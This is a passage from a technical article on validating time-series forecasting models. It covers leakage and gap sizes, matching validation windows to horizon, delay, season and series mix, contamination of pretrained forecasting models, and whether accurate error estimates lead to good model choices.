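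The inequality also counts future data without measuring the harm it does. Li bounds that harm, the bias from later training data, by $2M\beta_{\text{mix}}(\delta)$, where *M* is the largest possible loss, δ is the distance from a validation observation to the next training observation, and $\beta_{\text{mix}}$ measures how much past and future still depend on each other at that distance. The bound depends on how close the future data is, not on how much of it there is.

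This fits the experiment with random returns, where shuffled and contiguous folds used the same amount of future data. But the bound is a worst case. Shuffled k-fold can still work on an autoregressive series, even though neighbouring rows depend strongly on each other. Li covers this case with a tighter bound that depends on the learning algorithm, but a forecaster has no simple way to calculate it.

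### How wide the gap should be

Li recommends a gap of

$$H + c\tau, \qquad c \approx 2 \text{ to } 3$$

where *H* is the label horizon, the number of steps that a target covers, and τ is the dependence scale, measured as the time in which the autocorrelation of the inputs or losses falls by half. For 28-day sales totals and a half-life of seven days, the gap would be 42 to 49 days.

Li's own experiment allows a check. The targets covered 20 days, and the slowest input had a half-life of 40 days, so the rule gives a gap of 100 to 140 days. Li measured the false correlation with different gaps on each side of the validation day:

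| Days dropped on each side | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False correlation | 0.340 | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Two weeks were enough, but the rule requires at least 14 because it is sensitive to the slowly changing inputs, even though targets 20 days apart had nothing in common.

In other data the rule could be too lax. Li's theory defines τ as the time in which dependence falls by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, but the practical advice uses the half-life. After two or three half-lives, 12.5% to 25% of the original dependence remains. The multiplier is therefore a rule of thumb and does not follow from the theorem. *On Neighbourhood Cross Validation* suggests a gap wide enough to remove the significant autocorrelations of the model's errors. This is the better starting point, because k-fold is invalid for an autoregressive model when its errors are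 correlated.

A rolling origin needs only the *H* part of the gap. A training row whose target extends past the origin would use sales not yet known. Dropping more rows than that withholds recent data that the deployed model would have, which makes the validation error too high. Li's rolling test also uses a gap of *H* alone, although the written advice applies the longer formula to every gap.

A gap between the training and validation data, however long, does not correct for a changing series. If the shop's sales doubled in its fourth year, a model trained on the fifth year has already learned the new level before it "forecasts" the fourth. Li accepts this limit and recommends a rolling origin where conditions may change.

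### How large leakage is in practice

In *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting*, Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) forecast the hourly output of a small solar plant in Porto one day ahead and validated the same tree-based model in four ways. The errors are RMSEs as a percentage of the plant's capacity.

| Validation scheme | Error |
|---|---|
| Shuffled 10-fold | 11.02% |
| Cross-validation with whole days kept together | 11.61% |
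| Rolling origin, retrained monthly | 11.63% |
| Holdout of the final year | 11.69% |

Shuffling made the error look 5% to 6% smaller. This underestimate appeared mainly with the full set of inputs, which included past output and daily values that neighbouring hours share. With weather forecasts as the only inputs, all four schemes gave errors within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

A difference of 0.6 points is modest in a reported error, but it could matter more when choosing a model, because the seven best models in the study were within 0.21 points of each other. Khan and colleagues compared the schemes on only one model, so they do not show whether shuffling would have changed which model performed best. They note that most libraries for automated model search shuffle by default.

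Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, report larger effects. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, on 1,462 days of temperature data. In the "leaky" version, they cut the series into input windows and then split the windows into training and validation sets. In the "clean" version, they split the series first, so no window crossed the cut. With ten contiguous folds, the leaky RMSE was up to 20.5% lower (2.30 against 2.89). With single holdouts at the end of the series, the difference was mostly below 5%.

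These figures probably overstate the leakage. An RMSE 20.5% lower means a squared error 37% lower. Each fold has about 146 days, and only windows near its edges can share days with the training data. Even a generous count, with ten inputs spaced three days apart, gives about 60 such windows, or 41% of the fold. The model would have to forecast nearly all of them perfectly to produce the 37% drop.

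The clean version also removes legitimate information. On the first day of a holdout, a real forecaster knows the previous days' temperatures, but the clean version does not allow any window to reach back across the cut. In a chronological holdout, building windows before splitting the data need not leak information about the future. The study gives reason to be careful at the edges of folds, but 20% is not a reliable estimate of the effect of leakage.

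### Pretrained models that may already know the validation period

Developers train a time-series foundation model once, on a large collection of series, and users apply it to new series without further fitting. A user can split the data correctly and still have leakage, because the developers may have trained the model on data from the validation period. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) could not rule this out, since most developers do not publish the date on which their training data ends. The paper considers widespread contamination unlikely because most of the pretrained models did no better than standard econometric ones.

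*TSFMAudit* (2026) presents a method for detecting contamination that briefly trains a model on a dataset and uses how fast the model improves and how much its parameters change to judge whether it has seen the dataset before. Detecting contamination does not show how much it improved the model's score.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured the effect on Chronos, Amazon's family of forecasting models, in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They matched 299 windows of daily rainfall to the released Chronos training files and compared them with windows from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard the windows were to forecast, they put an upper limit of 5.2% on the advantage from having trained on a window, measured by the model's training loss. The limit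 rose to 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

They also added copies of series to the training data of six models. Most needed 8 to 80 exposures before their forecasts of the copied series measurably improved, and the one Moirai model they could test showed no improvement even after 320. They estimate that the original Chronos training used each day of the rainfall records only about once. Rainfall is a single, noisy variable, so other data may be easier to memorise. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which training on related series from the same dates changed a small model's error by about 12% on average.

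The obvious remedy is to validate on data from after the model's release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested 13 forecasting methods this way in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, using data from January 2026 onwards. Pretrained models did best on five of the seven groups of series. Theta, a classical method, did best on electricity data, and no method was distinguishable from the rest on exchange rates.

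The largest gain was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best pretrained model had a MASE 28% lower than the best classical method. Page views make up most of the training data for Google's TimesFM. TimesFM's lead over Chronos averaged 0.53 rank places on Wikipedia data and 0.09 elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test period prevents memorisation of the test data but does not remove the advantage of training on the same domain. TimesFM and Chronos differ in other ways too, so training data may not explain the whole difference.

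For someone who wants to forecast Wikipedia traffic, that familiarity is an advantage that lasts after deployment. It misleads only if the user expects the same accuracy in another domain. But memorising the validation data lowers the validation error without improving forecasts of the future. A fair comparison between a pretrained model and the shop's own models should therefore use only windows after the pretrained model's release. That can leave very little data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, had to shorten their monthly horizon from 18 months to 8.

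### Long and short series

Hewamalage and colleagues usually prefer a rolling origin for long series. For short ones, they recommend k-fold cross-validation, provided that the forecaster deals with non-stationarity and with autocorrelation in the errors. They reason that the first rounds of a rolling scheme would have too little training data, while k-fold trains every model on most of the series.

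But a short series gives little evidence on whether those conditions hold. With 40 errors, a Ljung-Box test of the first lag misses any autocorrelation below about 0.30. A trend or a change of level is also hard to distinguish from chance in so few observations. The bias that Lusompa identified disappears only in long series. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (Cooper, Simpson and colleagues, 2023) adds that large-sample results on validation schemes do not account for how sampling variability affects accuracy.

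Blocked folds with gaps can leave little training data when the series is short. With 60 monthly observations, five blocks and a gap of seven months on each side, validating on a middle block leaves only 34 months for training. A rolling origin that starts after month 36 has at least that much training data in every round and keeps the time order.

A long series does not always need a rolling origin either. In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira and colleagues found that blocked cross-validation gave the best error estimates for stationary series, and repeated holdout for the others. Stability therefore matters at least as much as length. K-fold is easiest to justify for a short series when other evidence, such as a long record of similar products, suggests that the series is stable, and when the candidates are one-step autoregressive models with plenty of lags. Exponential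 smoothing, a common choice for short series, cannot skip the held-out values as K-fold would require, but it needs so little data that even the early rounds of a rolling origin are usable.

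## Matching the validation window to the forecast

A validation split can test models on the wrong task even if it preserves time order and leaks nothing. The best model for forecasting tomorrow's sales in October may forecast poorly three weeks ahead in December. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) gives the general rule that the test data, the population of interest and the real use of the model should be consistent. Forecasters can't see the future data, but they usually know how far ahead they must forecast, how late the most recent data arrive, which inputs will be available, what time of year the forecast covers, and which series need forecasts.

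Even a simple case involves compromises. In a Kaggle contest run by Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, the training data ended on 15 August 2017 and the test period was 16 to 31 August. Thomas (2017), in *How (and why) to create a good validation set*, suggests validating on 1 to 15 August. That window is recent, but it is one day shorter than the test period and starts on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday. A window from 26 July to 10 August would match the length and the weekdays, but it would leave out the last five days of training data.

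### The same horizon

Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) reviewed six contests in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* and found that contestants in all six had successfully used a holdout as long as the forecast horizon. The main reason to match the horizon is that the best model can change with it. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, simulated short series in which each value depends on the one before. The forecaster can use a regression on the last known value, forecast zero, which is the series' long-run average, or mix the two. The best mix gives nearly all the weight to the regression when forecasting one step ahead, but nearly all to zero when forecasting twelve steps ahead, unless the series is very persistent.

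One-step methods can also favour models that are too complex for a long horizon. A regression's squared error on its *n* training observations is lower than its expected error on new data. Hansen shows that the difference is about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 B}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the forecast errors. For one-step forecasts with a constant error variance, *B* is simply *k*, the number of coefficients. Common selection criteria, such as the Akaike information criterion, add a penalty based on this value. But forecasts made several steps ahead have overlapping errors, so the same number of observations contains less information and the coefficients are less precise. In an example where the inputs have an autocorrelation of $\rho^j$ at lag *j*, Hansen finds

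$$B = k\left[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\rho^j\left(1-\frac{j}{h}\right)\right]$$

With ρ = 0.9, *B* is 3.5*k* for a horizon of 4 and 12.9*k* for a horizon of 28. *B* approaches *hk* as ρ approaches 1. A shop that used the standard penalty to choose a model for 28-day forecasts could therefore penalise each extra input less than a tenth as much as it should. Hansen recommends cross-validation that leaves out each observation and its *h* − 1 neighbours on either side, and sketches a proof that this method is approximately unbiased for stationary series.

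But matching the horizon reduces the amount of evidence. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, forecast 998 monthly series up to 18 months ahead with 12 simple methods. One of their selection rules uses the one-step validation error for every horizon. Another uses the error at each horizon separately, so it can choose one method for next month and a different one for next year. The first selection uses forecasts of months 49 to 90, which give 42 errors at one month ahead but only 25 at 18 months ahead. Those 25 overlap heavily, because the 42 months have room for only two separate 18-month windows. Another rule averages the error over all horizons, which uses more data but can hide a method's weakness at long range.

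The same problem occurs when economists estimate the effect of a policy by predicting what would have happened without it. *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) combines a time-series forecast with data from places that did not adopt the policy. The forecast has little bias over a short validation horizon, but its bias builds up over a longer one, so validation then gives it less weight. The paper recommends validating at the horizon that matters for the policy question, but notes that a longer horizon leaves less data for validation. When data are scarce, a forecaster may have to validate at a somewhat shorter horizon than the real one, which makes the choice of model less noisy but also less relevant.

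### The same delay before the first forecast

There is sometimes a gap between the last known value and the first day that needs a forecast. In Kaggle's Wikipedia contest, for example, entrants had to forecast page views 12 to 42 days after the end of the data. Validation should then skip the first 11 days after each origin and score only the next 31.

Suppose the shop's sales figures reach the forecaster a week late. On the evening of day 1,948, the latest known sales are from day 1,941, and the shop needs forecasts for days 1,949 to 1,976. A matching split trains the model on days 1 to 1,906, skips days 1,907 to 1,913, and validates on days 1,914 to 1,941. The deployed model will also lack the week of sales just before its forecast, so the gap does not make the validation error too high.

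A model can also become outdated between retrainings. For a process that changes over time, Camacho recommends separating the training and test data by the length of time the model will run without an update. If the shop retrains every 12 weeks, this test measures how the model performs just before retraining, when it is oldest. To estimate the average error in use, the shop should validate over the whole 12 weeks, since the model will be new for part of that time.

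Kaggle contests often add a gap between the end of the training data and the start of the forecast period. Bojer and Meldgaard point out that contestants usually can't retrain on the data behind the public leaderboard, so their models have to forecast further ahead than they otherwise would.

This delay mattered in a contest run by Grupo Bimbo, a Mexican bakery company. Contestants had seven weeks of sales and had to forecast the next two. The public score covered week 8, and the private score covered week 9. A model could use the previous week's sales as an input for week 8 but not for week 9, because contestants did not have the sales for week 8.

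An ordinary holdout on week 7 therefore tested the wrong task, because it let models use sales from week 6. The table compares this holdout with the final forecast and two alternatives. "Inputs" means the weeks of past sales that the contestant uses to calculate lags and averages.

| | Training target | Training inputs | Forecast target | Forecast inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final forecast | week 7 | weeks 1–5 | week 9 | weeks 1–7 |
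| Ordinary holdout | week 6 | weeks 1–5 | week 7 | weeks 1–6 |
| Holdout without last week's sales | week 6 | weeks 1–4 | week 7 | weeks 1–5 |
| Exact copy of the final task | week 5 | weeks 1–3 | week 7 | weeks 1–5 |

The exact copy has the right delay throughout, but it leaves very little data. Many products went to a given store in only one to three of the seven weeks, so averages over three weeks would be unreliable. The holdout without last week's sales keeps more data but has a small leak. The model learns from week 6 sales, which a forecaster at the end of week 5 would not know. This is probably a reasonable compromise for choosing a model, because every candidate benefits from the same leak.

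The public leaderboard had the same flaw as the ordinary holdout. A contestant could rise on it by using week 7's sales well to forecast week 8, which would not help with week 9. Forecasting week 8 without any week 7 data would lower a contestant's public rank but make the public score a better guide to the private result.

### The same information

Inputs other than past sales also need to be limited to what was known at the forecast origin. A restaurant that uses data up to 22 April to forecast its visitors for 20 May knows only the bookings received by then. When it validates on last year's dates, its database also contains bookings made after the validation origin, and these need to be excluded. Otherwise, a model that relies heavily on bookings will look more accurate than it is.

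Weather raises a similar problem, because past records contain the actual weather while a real forecaster has only a weather forecast. But validation with the actual weather can still be informative if it shows that weather helps little. In a Kaggle contest on Walmart's sales around storms, contestants had the actual weather, and the winner reported that it did not improve the forecasts much. A weather forecast would presumably have helped even less. Bojer and Meldgaard also found that, across the contests, promotions, holidays and reservations, which a business knows in advance, were often very useful, while weather and economic indicators, which it would have to forecast, added little.

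Camacho's rule also helps decide which calculations are legitimate. Normalising the whole series before the split leaks information, but a model can subtract the average of its latest input window, because that window will also be available for a real forecast.

### The same season, or the same recent conditions

Suppose day 1,941 of the shop's history is 30 November, and the shop needs a forecast for 1 to 28 December. A validation window covering the latest 28 days has the current sales level and trend, and mostly the current products, but it doesn't include Christmas. The same weeks a year earlier do include Christmas, but the sales level, prices and products may have changed since. Going back 365 days keeps the same dates but shifts the weekdays by one. To keep the same weekdays, the shop would have to go back 364 days, which shifts the dates by one.

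A validation window from the wrong season can still lead to the right model. If every model's error doubles in December because sales double, a November window underestimates the errors but still ranks the models correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the models differ in how they handle the season. A model with no adjustment for Christmas may have the lowest error in November because it is simpler, then do badly in December.

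Two Kaggle contests show how the balance between recency and seasonality can change with the horizon. The Favorita winner trained on only the latest one, three or five months of several years of data, because this gave better validation results. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that this worked because sales had a trend and the horizon was only 16 days. In Walmart's first contest, the horizon was up to 39 weeks and seasonality was crucial. All of the top eight contestants shifted the data so that holidays fell in the same weeks each year. The third-placed entry averaged the two closest weeks from the previous year, with adjustments for growth and warm days, and its error was only 4% higher than the winner's. These results concern the choice of training data and don't directly compare validation windows, but they suggest that a recent window is safer for short forecasts within one season, and that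 a long forecast needs a window that includes the seasons being forecast.

A forecaster can also test this choice on past data. *TW3Cast* (2026) describes a system that chooses among fine-tuned foundation models by validating them on windows from the end of the training data, on the grounds that old conditions can mislead the choice on long series. Before relying on a selection rule, the developers used it to choose a model on older windows, then scored that model on more recent ones. They repeated this over hundreds of draws.

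The shop could do the same for two rules, "choose the model that was best in the last 28 days" and "choose the model that was best in the same weeks last year". Three years would give it 39 separate 28-day periods for comparing them. That might be enough to find the better rule for ordinary months, but only three would be in December. It would be more practical to use past Decembers to decide how to model Christmas, and recent windows to decide how quickly the model should adapt to changes in level.

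### One Golden Week in the training data

The conflict was sharper in the Recruit contest, where contestants forecast daily visitors to 821 Japanese restaurants. The training data ran from January 2016 to 22 April 2017, and the test period covered the following 39 days. *Recruit Restaurant Visitor Forecasting* (2020), a write-up of one project, explains that the public score came from the earlier part of the test period and the private score from the later part.

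The test period included Golden Week, a cluster of public holidays on 29 April and 3, 4 and 5 May. Lonely Planet's *A guide to Golden Week in Japan* describes it as one of the busiest times of the year for domestic travel. The training data contained only one earlier Golden Week, in 2016.

A holdout of the latest 39 days would run from 15 March to 22 April 2017 and contain no Golden Week. A holdout of the test period's dates a year earlier, 23 April to 31 May 2016, would contain one, but it would leave less than four months of earlier data for training, with no Golden Week in it. Contestants could use the 2016 holiday to train a model or to validate it, but they could not do both without training on data from the validation period.

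Some contestants avoided the problem by recoding each holiday as a Saturday, the day before it as a Friday and the day after it as a Monday. A model could then apply what it had learned from more than 60 ordinary weekends. The recoding also makes validation easier, because a contestant can check it on other public holidays in the training data. Bojer and Meldgaard report that several leading contestants tested the recoding after the contest and found that it generally improved their results significantly, although the winning team had not used it.

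The contestants in seventh and eighth place also did well, although they used standard k-fold cross-validation, which ignores time order and so did not match the task. Their models may have done well for other reasons, so two entries are not enough to conclude that k-fold was as good as a holdout. But k-fold did have the advantage of including the 2016 Golden Week in its validation data.

### The same mix of series

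A global model may have to forecast series that were not in its training data. Thomas gives an example from outside forecasting, a Kaggle contest to identify fish in photographs from fishing boats. The test photographs came from boats that were not in the training data, so a good validation set also needed boats that the model had not seen. If the same boats appeared in the training and validation sets, a model could do well in validation by recognising details of those boats.

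Series-wise validation tests a global model on later data from series it was not trained on. Suppose a chain has 3,000 products and trains the model on 2,100 of them, using sales up to day 1,913. It then gives the model the past sales of the other 900 products as inputs and scores its forecasts of their sales for days 1,914 to 1,941. In ordinary time-wise validation, the chain would train the model on all 3,000 products up to day 1,913 and score its forecasts of their sales over the next 28 days. Series-wise validation cannot be used for local models, because each one is fitted only to its own series.

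In a November 2026 study, Cerqueira and colleagues compared time-wise validation with six series-wise schemes, including a single holdout of 30% of the series, five-fold cross-validation over series, and versions with repeated random samples. They used 10 neural network architectures and 11 datasets with 5,776 series in total, and ran everything with three random seeds. They used each scheme to choose one architecture per dataset, then retrained that architecture and tested it on later data.

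In the main experiment, 30% of the series appeared only in the test. In a second experiment, all series were available from the start. The table gives the range across the six series-wise schemes.

| | Time-wise, 30% new | Series-wise, 30% new | Time-wise, all known | Series-wise, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute estimation error | 0.109 | 0.120–0.141 | 0.092 | 0.105–0.127 |
| Rate of over-optimism | 32% | 26–37% | 31% | 24–42% |
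| Selection accuracy | 27% | 15–36% | 33% | 27–45% |
| Average rank on test data (1 is best, 7 worst) | 4.9 | 3.5–4.3 | 3.5 | 3.9–4.4 |
| Average test MASE | 0.883 | 0.857–0.877 | 0.849 | 0.859–0.871 |

(The estimation error with all series known leaves out one series-wise scheme, the repeated bootstrap. Its value was 14.3, probably because a model failed to train properly.)

Time-wise validation gave the most accurate error estimates whether or not some series were new. It also led to the best forecasts when all series were known, but to the worst on average when some were new. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that forecasters should use series-wise validation if they expect new series and time-wise validation otherwise. Their explanation is that time-wise validation favors models that are good at continuing familiar series, while series-wise validation favors models that transfer to unfamiliar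 ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the advantage with new series is weak. The single series-wise holdout had the best selection accuracy, 36%, finding the best architecture in 12 of 33 cases. Time-wise validation found it in 9. Both did much better than a random choice, which would succeed in about 3, but a difference of three cases could easily be chance. The series-wise holdout was ahead with two of the seeds, by 5 to 2 and 4 to 2, but behind with the other, by 3 to 5.

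The 33 cases are also not independent, since they come from the same 11 datasets. Two of the three seeds gave exactly the same test MASE under time-wise validation on 10 of the 11 datasets, so one of those two seeds added almost no new information about time-wise validation.

Much of the difference in average MASE comes from a single dataset, daily weather measurements with only 21 series. Time-wise validation led to a MASE of 1.115 on this dataset, compared with 0.920 for the series-wise holdout. The gap between the two schemes is 0.025 over all 11 datasets, but it falls to 0.008, or about 1% of the error, without the weather data. Series-wise validation still has the better average rank, a measure less affected by one extreme result, so the weather data do not explain the whole difference.

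None of the seven schemes matched the main test exactly. In that test, 70% of the series were also in the training data and 30% were new. Time-wise validation used only series from the training data, while the series-wise schemes used only new ones. This may explain why the time-wise error estimates were closer, since most of the test series were also in the training data. The study did not try a better match, which would be to withhold 30% of the series from training and then validate on the later data of all the series.

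The model in the study had not trained on the new series, but it received their earlier values as inputs when it made a forecast. A retail chain is in a similar position when it takes over another company's stores along with their sales records. A newly launched product has no sales history, so a model that transfers well between established products may still forecast a launch badly. To test forecasts for launches, the forecaster needs a time-wise holdout that includes products launched during the validation window and uses only the information available before their launch. In the Bimbo contest, many store-product combinations first appeared in the test weeks. A holdout on week 7 would include such first appearances, provided the contestant did not remove combinations with no earlier sales.

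## Does a good error estimate lead to a good choice of model?

The example of four models and two schemes showed that a validation scheme can misjudge every model's error and still rank the models correctly, but not how often this happens on real data. Most comparisons of schemes have measured only how close validation error comes to test error, one model at a time. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, believe they were the first to measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using a given scheme to choose a model. Their results don't match the advice from the studies of estimation error.

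### Error estimates on stationary and non-stationary series

In 2012, Bergmeir and Benítez compared six validation procedures, using four regression methods on artificial and real series. Some procedures were versions of cross-validation, and the others validated on the last block. Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical harm from the dependence between neighbouring observations or from changes in the process over time, and cross-validation gave more robust results than validation on the last block. They recommended blocked folds as the standard method.

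The study compared an average over several folds with the score from a single block, so the robustness probably comes from covering more of the series. The result may therefore reflect the use of several validation windows, which a rolling origin also provides. The series were also stationary, which favours schemes that ignore time order.

Cerqueira's group dealt with both problems in a 2019 study of 174 real series, of which a statistical test classed 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. They compared 11 schemes, including several with more than one origin, on three kinds of model. For each series, they ranked the schemes by the absolute difference between validation and test RMSE. The result mentioned earlier, that blocked folds suit stationary series and repeated holdout suits the others, is based on average ranks. Shuffled folds did badly in both groups and tended to underestimate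 the error, while most other schemes overestimated it. The ranks varied a lot between series, so the best scheme on average was often not the best for a particular series.

### How much change it takes to upset cross-validation

Real series change in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which change makes a validation scheme less accurate. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) used artificial series that each changed in only one way. Schnaubelt generated 1,000 series for each kind of change, each with 10,000 observations from an autoregressive process with one to five lags. The validation schemes could use the first 80% of each series, and the test error was measured on the last 20%. Error was the share of variance unexplained by the model.

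The table shows the typical size of the estimation error for linear regression, in percentage points of variance. The figures are square roots of Schnaubelt's mean squared errors.

| What changes over time | Last 10% held out | Shuffled 10-fold | Blocked 10-fold | Expanding rolling origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Lag coefficients shrink by 10% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
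| Lag coefficients rise and fall in cycles | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Lag coefficients drift at random | 9.7 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| The average level jumps | 10.4 | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 |

When conditions are stable, shuffled and blocked folds both choose models slightly better than a rolling origin does, and much better than a small holdout does. A steady or random drift in the coefficients reverses this, because folds give old conditions as much weight as recent ones. Cycles hurt cross-validation less, since old conditions return. When the level jumps, the main problem is shuffling, because it lets the model learn the current level from neighbouring training rows, an advantage that blocked folds mostly remove.

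Schnaubelt also varied the strength of the change. When the coefficients shrank by less than about 6% over the series, all the schemes did about equally well except the single holdout, which was worse. Between 6% and 18%, rolling-origin schemes had the smallest errors, and above 18%, validating on the last 10% of the data worked best. These thresholds apply to linear regression on 10,000 observations. When the task was only to predict whether the next value would be higher or lower, folds and rolling origins performed similarly until the shrinkage reached about 15%.

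The length of the series matters too. With shrinkage of 10%, cross-validation was best on series with fewer than about 2,000 observations. Schnaubelt explains this with an approximation for a model with one lag. Leaving out a small term for changes within the training period, the share of variance that the model explains is

$$R^2 \approx \phi_v^2 - (\phi_v - \phi_t)^2 - \frac{1-\phi_t^2}{n}$$

where $\phi_t$ is the true lag coefficient during training, $\phi_v$ is its value during validation, and *n* is the number of training observations. The first term is the best possible result, the second is the cost of learning an outdated coefficient, and the third is the cost of learning from limited data.

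Suppose the coefficient was 0.5 during training and is 0.45 during validation. The outdated coefficient adds 0.0025 to the expected squared error and limited data adds 0.75/*n*, so the two are equal at 300 observations. A scheme that trains on more data has the advantage when *n* is well below 300, but how closely the training and validation periods match is more important when *n* is well above it.

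Schnaubelt splits the squared estimation error into a bias, which is the average error over many series, and a variance around it. In most experiments, the variance was by far the larger part. Schnaubelt argues that low bias is preferable for reporting accuracy and low variance for choosing a model. But Schnaubelt assessed each model separately and did not use the validation schemes to choose between them, so the experiments do not test this argument directly.

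### Choosing among 50 models on 3,111 series

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares used each of ten validation schemes to choose among 50 autoregressive models, based on the first 70% of a series. The best model was the one with the lowest RMSE when forecasting one step ahead on the last 30%. They did this for 3,111 series with at least 500 observations each, of which 2,937 were daily series from the M4 forecasting competition and 174 came from their earlier study.

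The next table gives their results when the schemes averaged errors over rounds. Regret is again a percentage of the best model's error, and each value is the median over all series in the group, including those where the choice was correct.

| Scheme | Best model chosen | Regret, all series | Regret, under 1,000 observations | Regret, longer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding rolling origin | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% | 0.24% |
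| Blocked folds | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.25% |
| Blocked folds with a gap | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% | 0.26% |
| Shuffled folds, neighbours dropped | 7% | 0.30% | 1.33% | 0.26% |
| Expanding rolling origin with a gap | 9% | 0.30% | 1.48% | 0.26% |
| Shuffled folds | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% | 0.29% |
| Sliding rolling origin | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% | 0.28% |
| Trimmed rolling origin | 9% | 0.35% | 1.39% | 0.30% |
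| Repeated holdout | 8% | 0.35% | 1.40% | 0.30% |
| Single holdout | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% | 0.51% |

Every scheme picked the best model more often than the 2% expected from a random choice, but none did so more than 10% of the time. A wrong choice typically increased the error only slightly. If the best model's RMSE is 20 loaves, a regret of 0.3% adds 0.06 loaves.

Shuffled folds had estimated errors badly, but their median regret was only 0.04 points above that of the best scheme, and they were among the best schemes on the short series. Repeated holdout had given the best error estimates for non-stationary series, but here its regret was slightly higher than that of shuffled folds. The two studies used different models and mostly different series, so their results aren't exactly comparable. Still, they don't support using the accuracy of error estimates to choose a scheme for model selection.

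The single holdout was the exception, with a median regret about twice that of the best schemes, both on the long series and across the whole collection. Cerqueira and colleagues advise against it unless the series is long. Even then, the main reason to use it is speed, since it was the fastest of the ten schemes and shuffled cross-validation was on average the slowest.

All ten schemes had very large losses on some series, which the medians don't show. For blocked folds, the 25th and 75th percentiles of regret were 0.68 percentage points apart. Regret can't be negative, so the 75th percentile was at least 0.68%, and a quarter of the series lost at least that much. For a single holdout on short series, the gap was 5.77 points, so a quarter of those series lost at least 5.77%. A company that forecasts thousands of products may care more about its average or total loss than about the median,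 and the average is probably much higher because the distribution is so lopsided.

These results are limited in scope because daily series from a single competition make up 94% of the collection. The forecasts were also all one step ahead, and all the models used lags of the series as inputs, so the study provides little evidence about longer horizons or about choosing between, for example, exponential smoothing and a neural network. But in a 2026 study of global models, Cerqueira and colleagues found a similar difference between estimating errors and choosing models when some of the series were new.

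### Why a scheme can miss the best model and lose little

Many of the 50 models were nearly the same. They came from 11 algorithms with different settings. Five were linear regressions that differed only in how they mixed two penalties, and others were random forests with 250 or 500 trees. Doubling the number of trees usually changes the forecasts very little, so it is largely a matter of luck which of the two forests has the lower test error and whether validation picks that one.

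Blocked folds found the best model 10% of the time, but validation may still have been useful in the other 90% of cases. A scheme that always narrowed the 50 models down to the ten best and then picked one of those at random would have the same accuracy, and its regret would be close to zero if the ten had nearly equal test errors. The low regret doesn't show how useful validation was, though. If most of the 50 models were close to the best, even a random choice would have had low regret, and the study doesn't report the regret for a random choice.

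*4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting app, also suggests that the best model is hard to identify. It used cross-validation to choose among ten models on each of 59 series from the M4 competition, and a statistical procedure to find the models that could not be distinguished from the best on the test data. On average, about four of the ten models were in this group, so there was often no clear best model even on the test data.

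Choosing the wrong model can do more harm at a longer horizon. When the models forecast 12 steps ahead, the chosen model had a lower test RMSE than a benchmark forecast in only 36% of the series, while at least one of the ten models beat the benchmark in 68%. Part of this gap comes from hindsight, because the best of ten test scores will sometimes beat the benchmark by luck. But the chosen model was significantly worse than the benchmark in 17% of the series, where a user would have done better to keep the benchmark.

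### When a shared bias cancels

An error that two models share cannot change their order, as the inequality for the four-model example showed. A similar calculation gives the chance of a wrong order when the scores are also noisy. Suppose model 1 is truly better than model 2 by an amount Δ. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the average estimation errors of the two models under some validation scheme, and let *s* be the standard deviation of the difference between their estimation errors. If that difference is roughly normal, the probability that validation ranks them wrongly is

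$$\Phi\left(\frac{(b_1 - b_2) - \Delta}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, with Δ equal to 1.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | *s* | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | 0 | 0 | 3 | 37% |
| Shuffled folds, equal leakage | −6 | −6 | 1 | 16% |
| Shuffled folds, more leakage for model 2 | −6 | −8 | 1 | 84% |

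The holdout has no bias, but it covers only one period, so its scores are noisy. Shuffled folds make both errors too low by 6, but they average over the whole series and choose the better model more often. This is the most likely explanation for the results on the 3,111 series. All 50 models forecast from the same lags, so leakage probably lowered their errors by similar amounts. Many of the series may also have had little leakage, given the theorem that shuffled folds are valid when the lags leave no correlation in a model's errors.

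In the last row, leakage lowers model 2's validation error more than model 1's, so the worse model usually has the lower validation error. Extra validation data would make this more likely, because the chance of choosing the wrong model rises towards 100% as *s* shrinks towards zero.

The formula also qualifies Schnaubelt's advice to look for a low variance. If both models' estimation errors have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of *r*, then

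$$s = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If two models' estimation errors each have a standard deviation σ of 3, the standard deviation *s* of the difference between them is 4.2 when the errors are uncorrelated but only about 1 when their correlation is 0.94. Models often do well or badly in the same periods. An unusually calm validation window makes all of them look good, which adds to the variance of each model's estimation error but has little effect on their ranking. A validation scheme can therefore be better for choosing between models than the variance of a single model's estimation error suggests.

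### When a shared bias does not cancel

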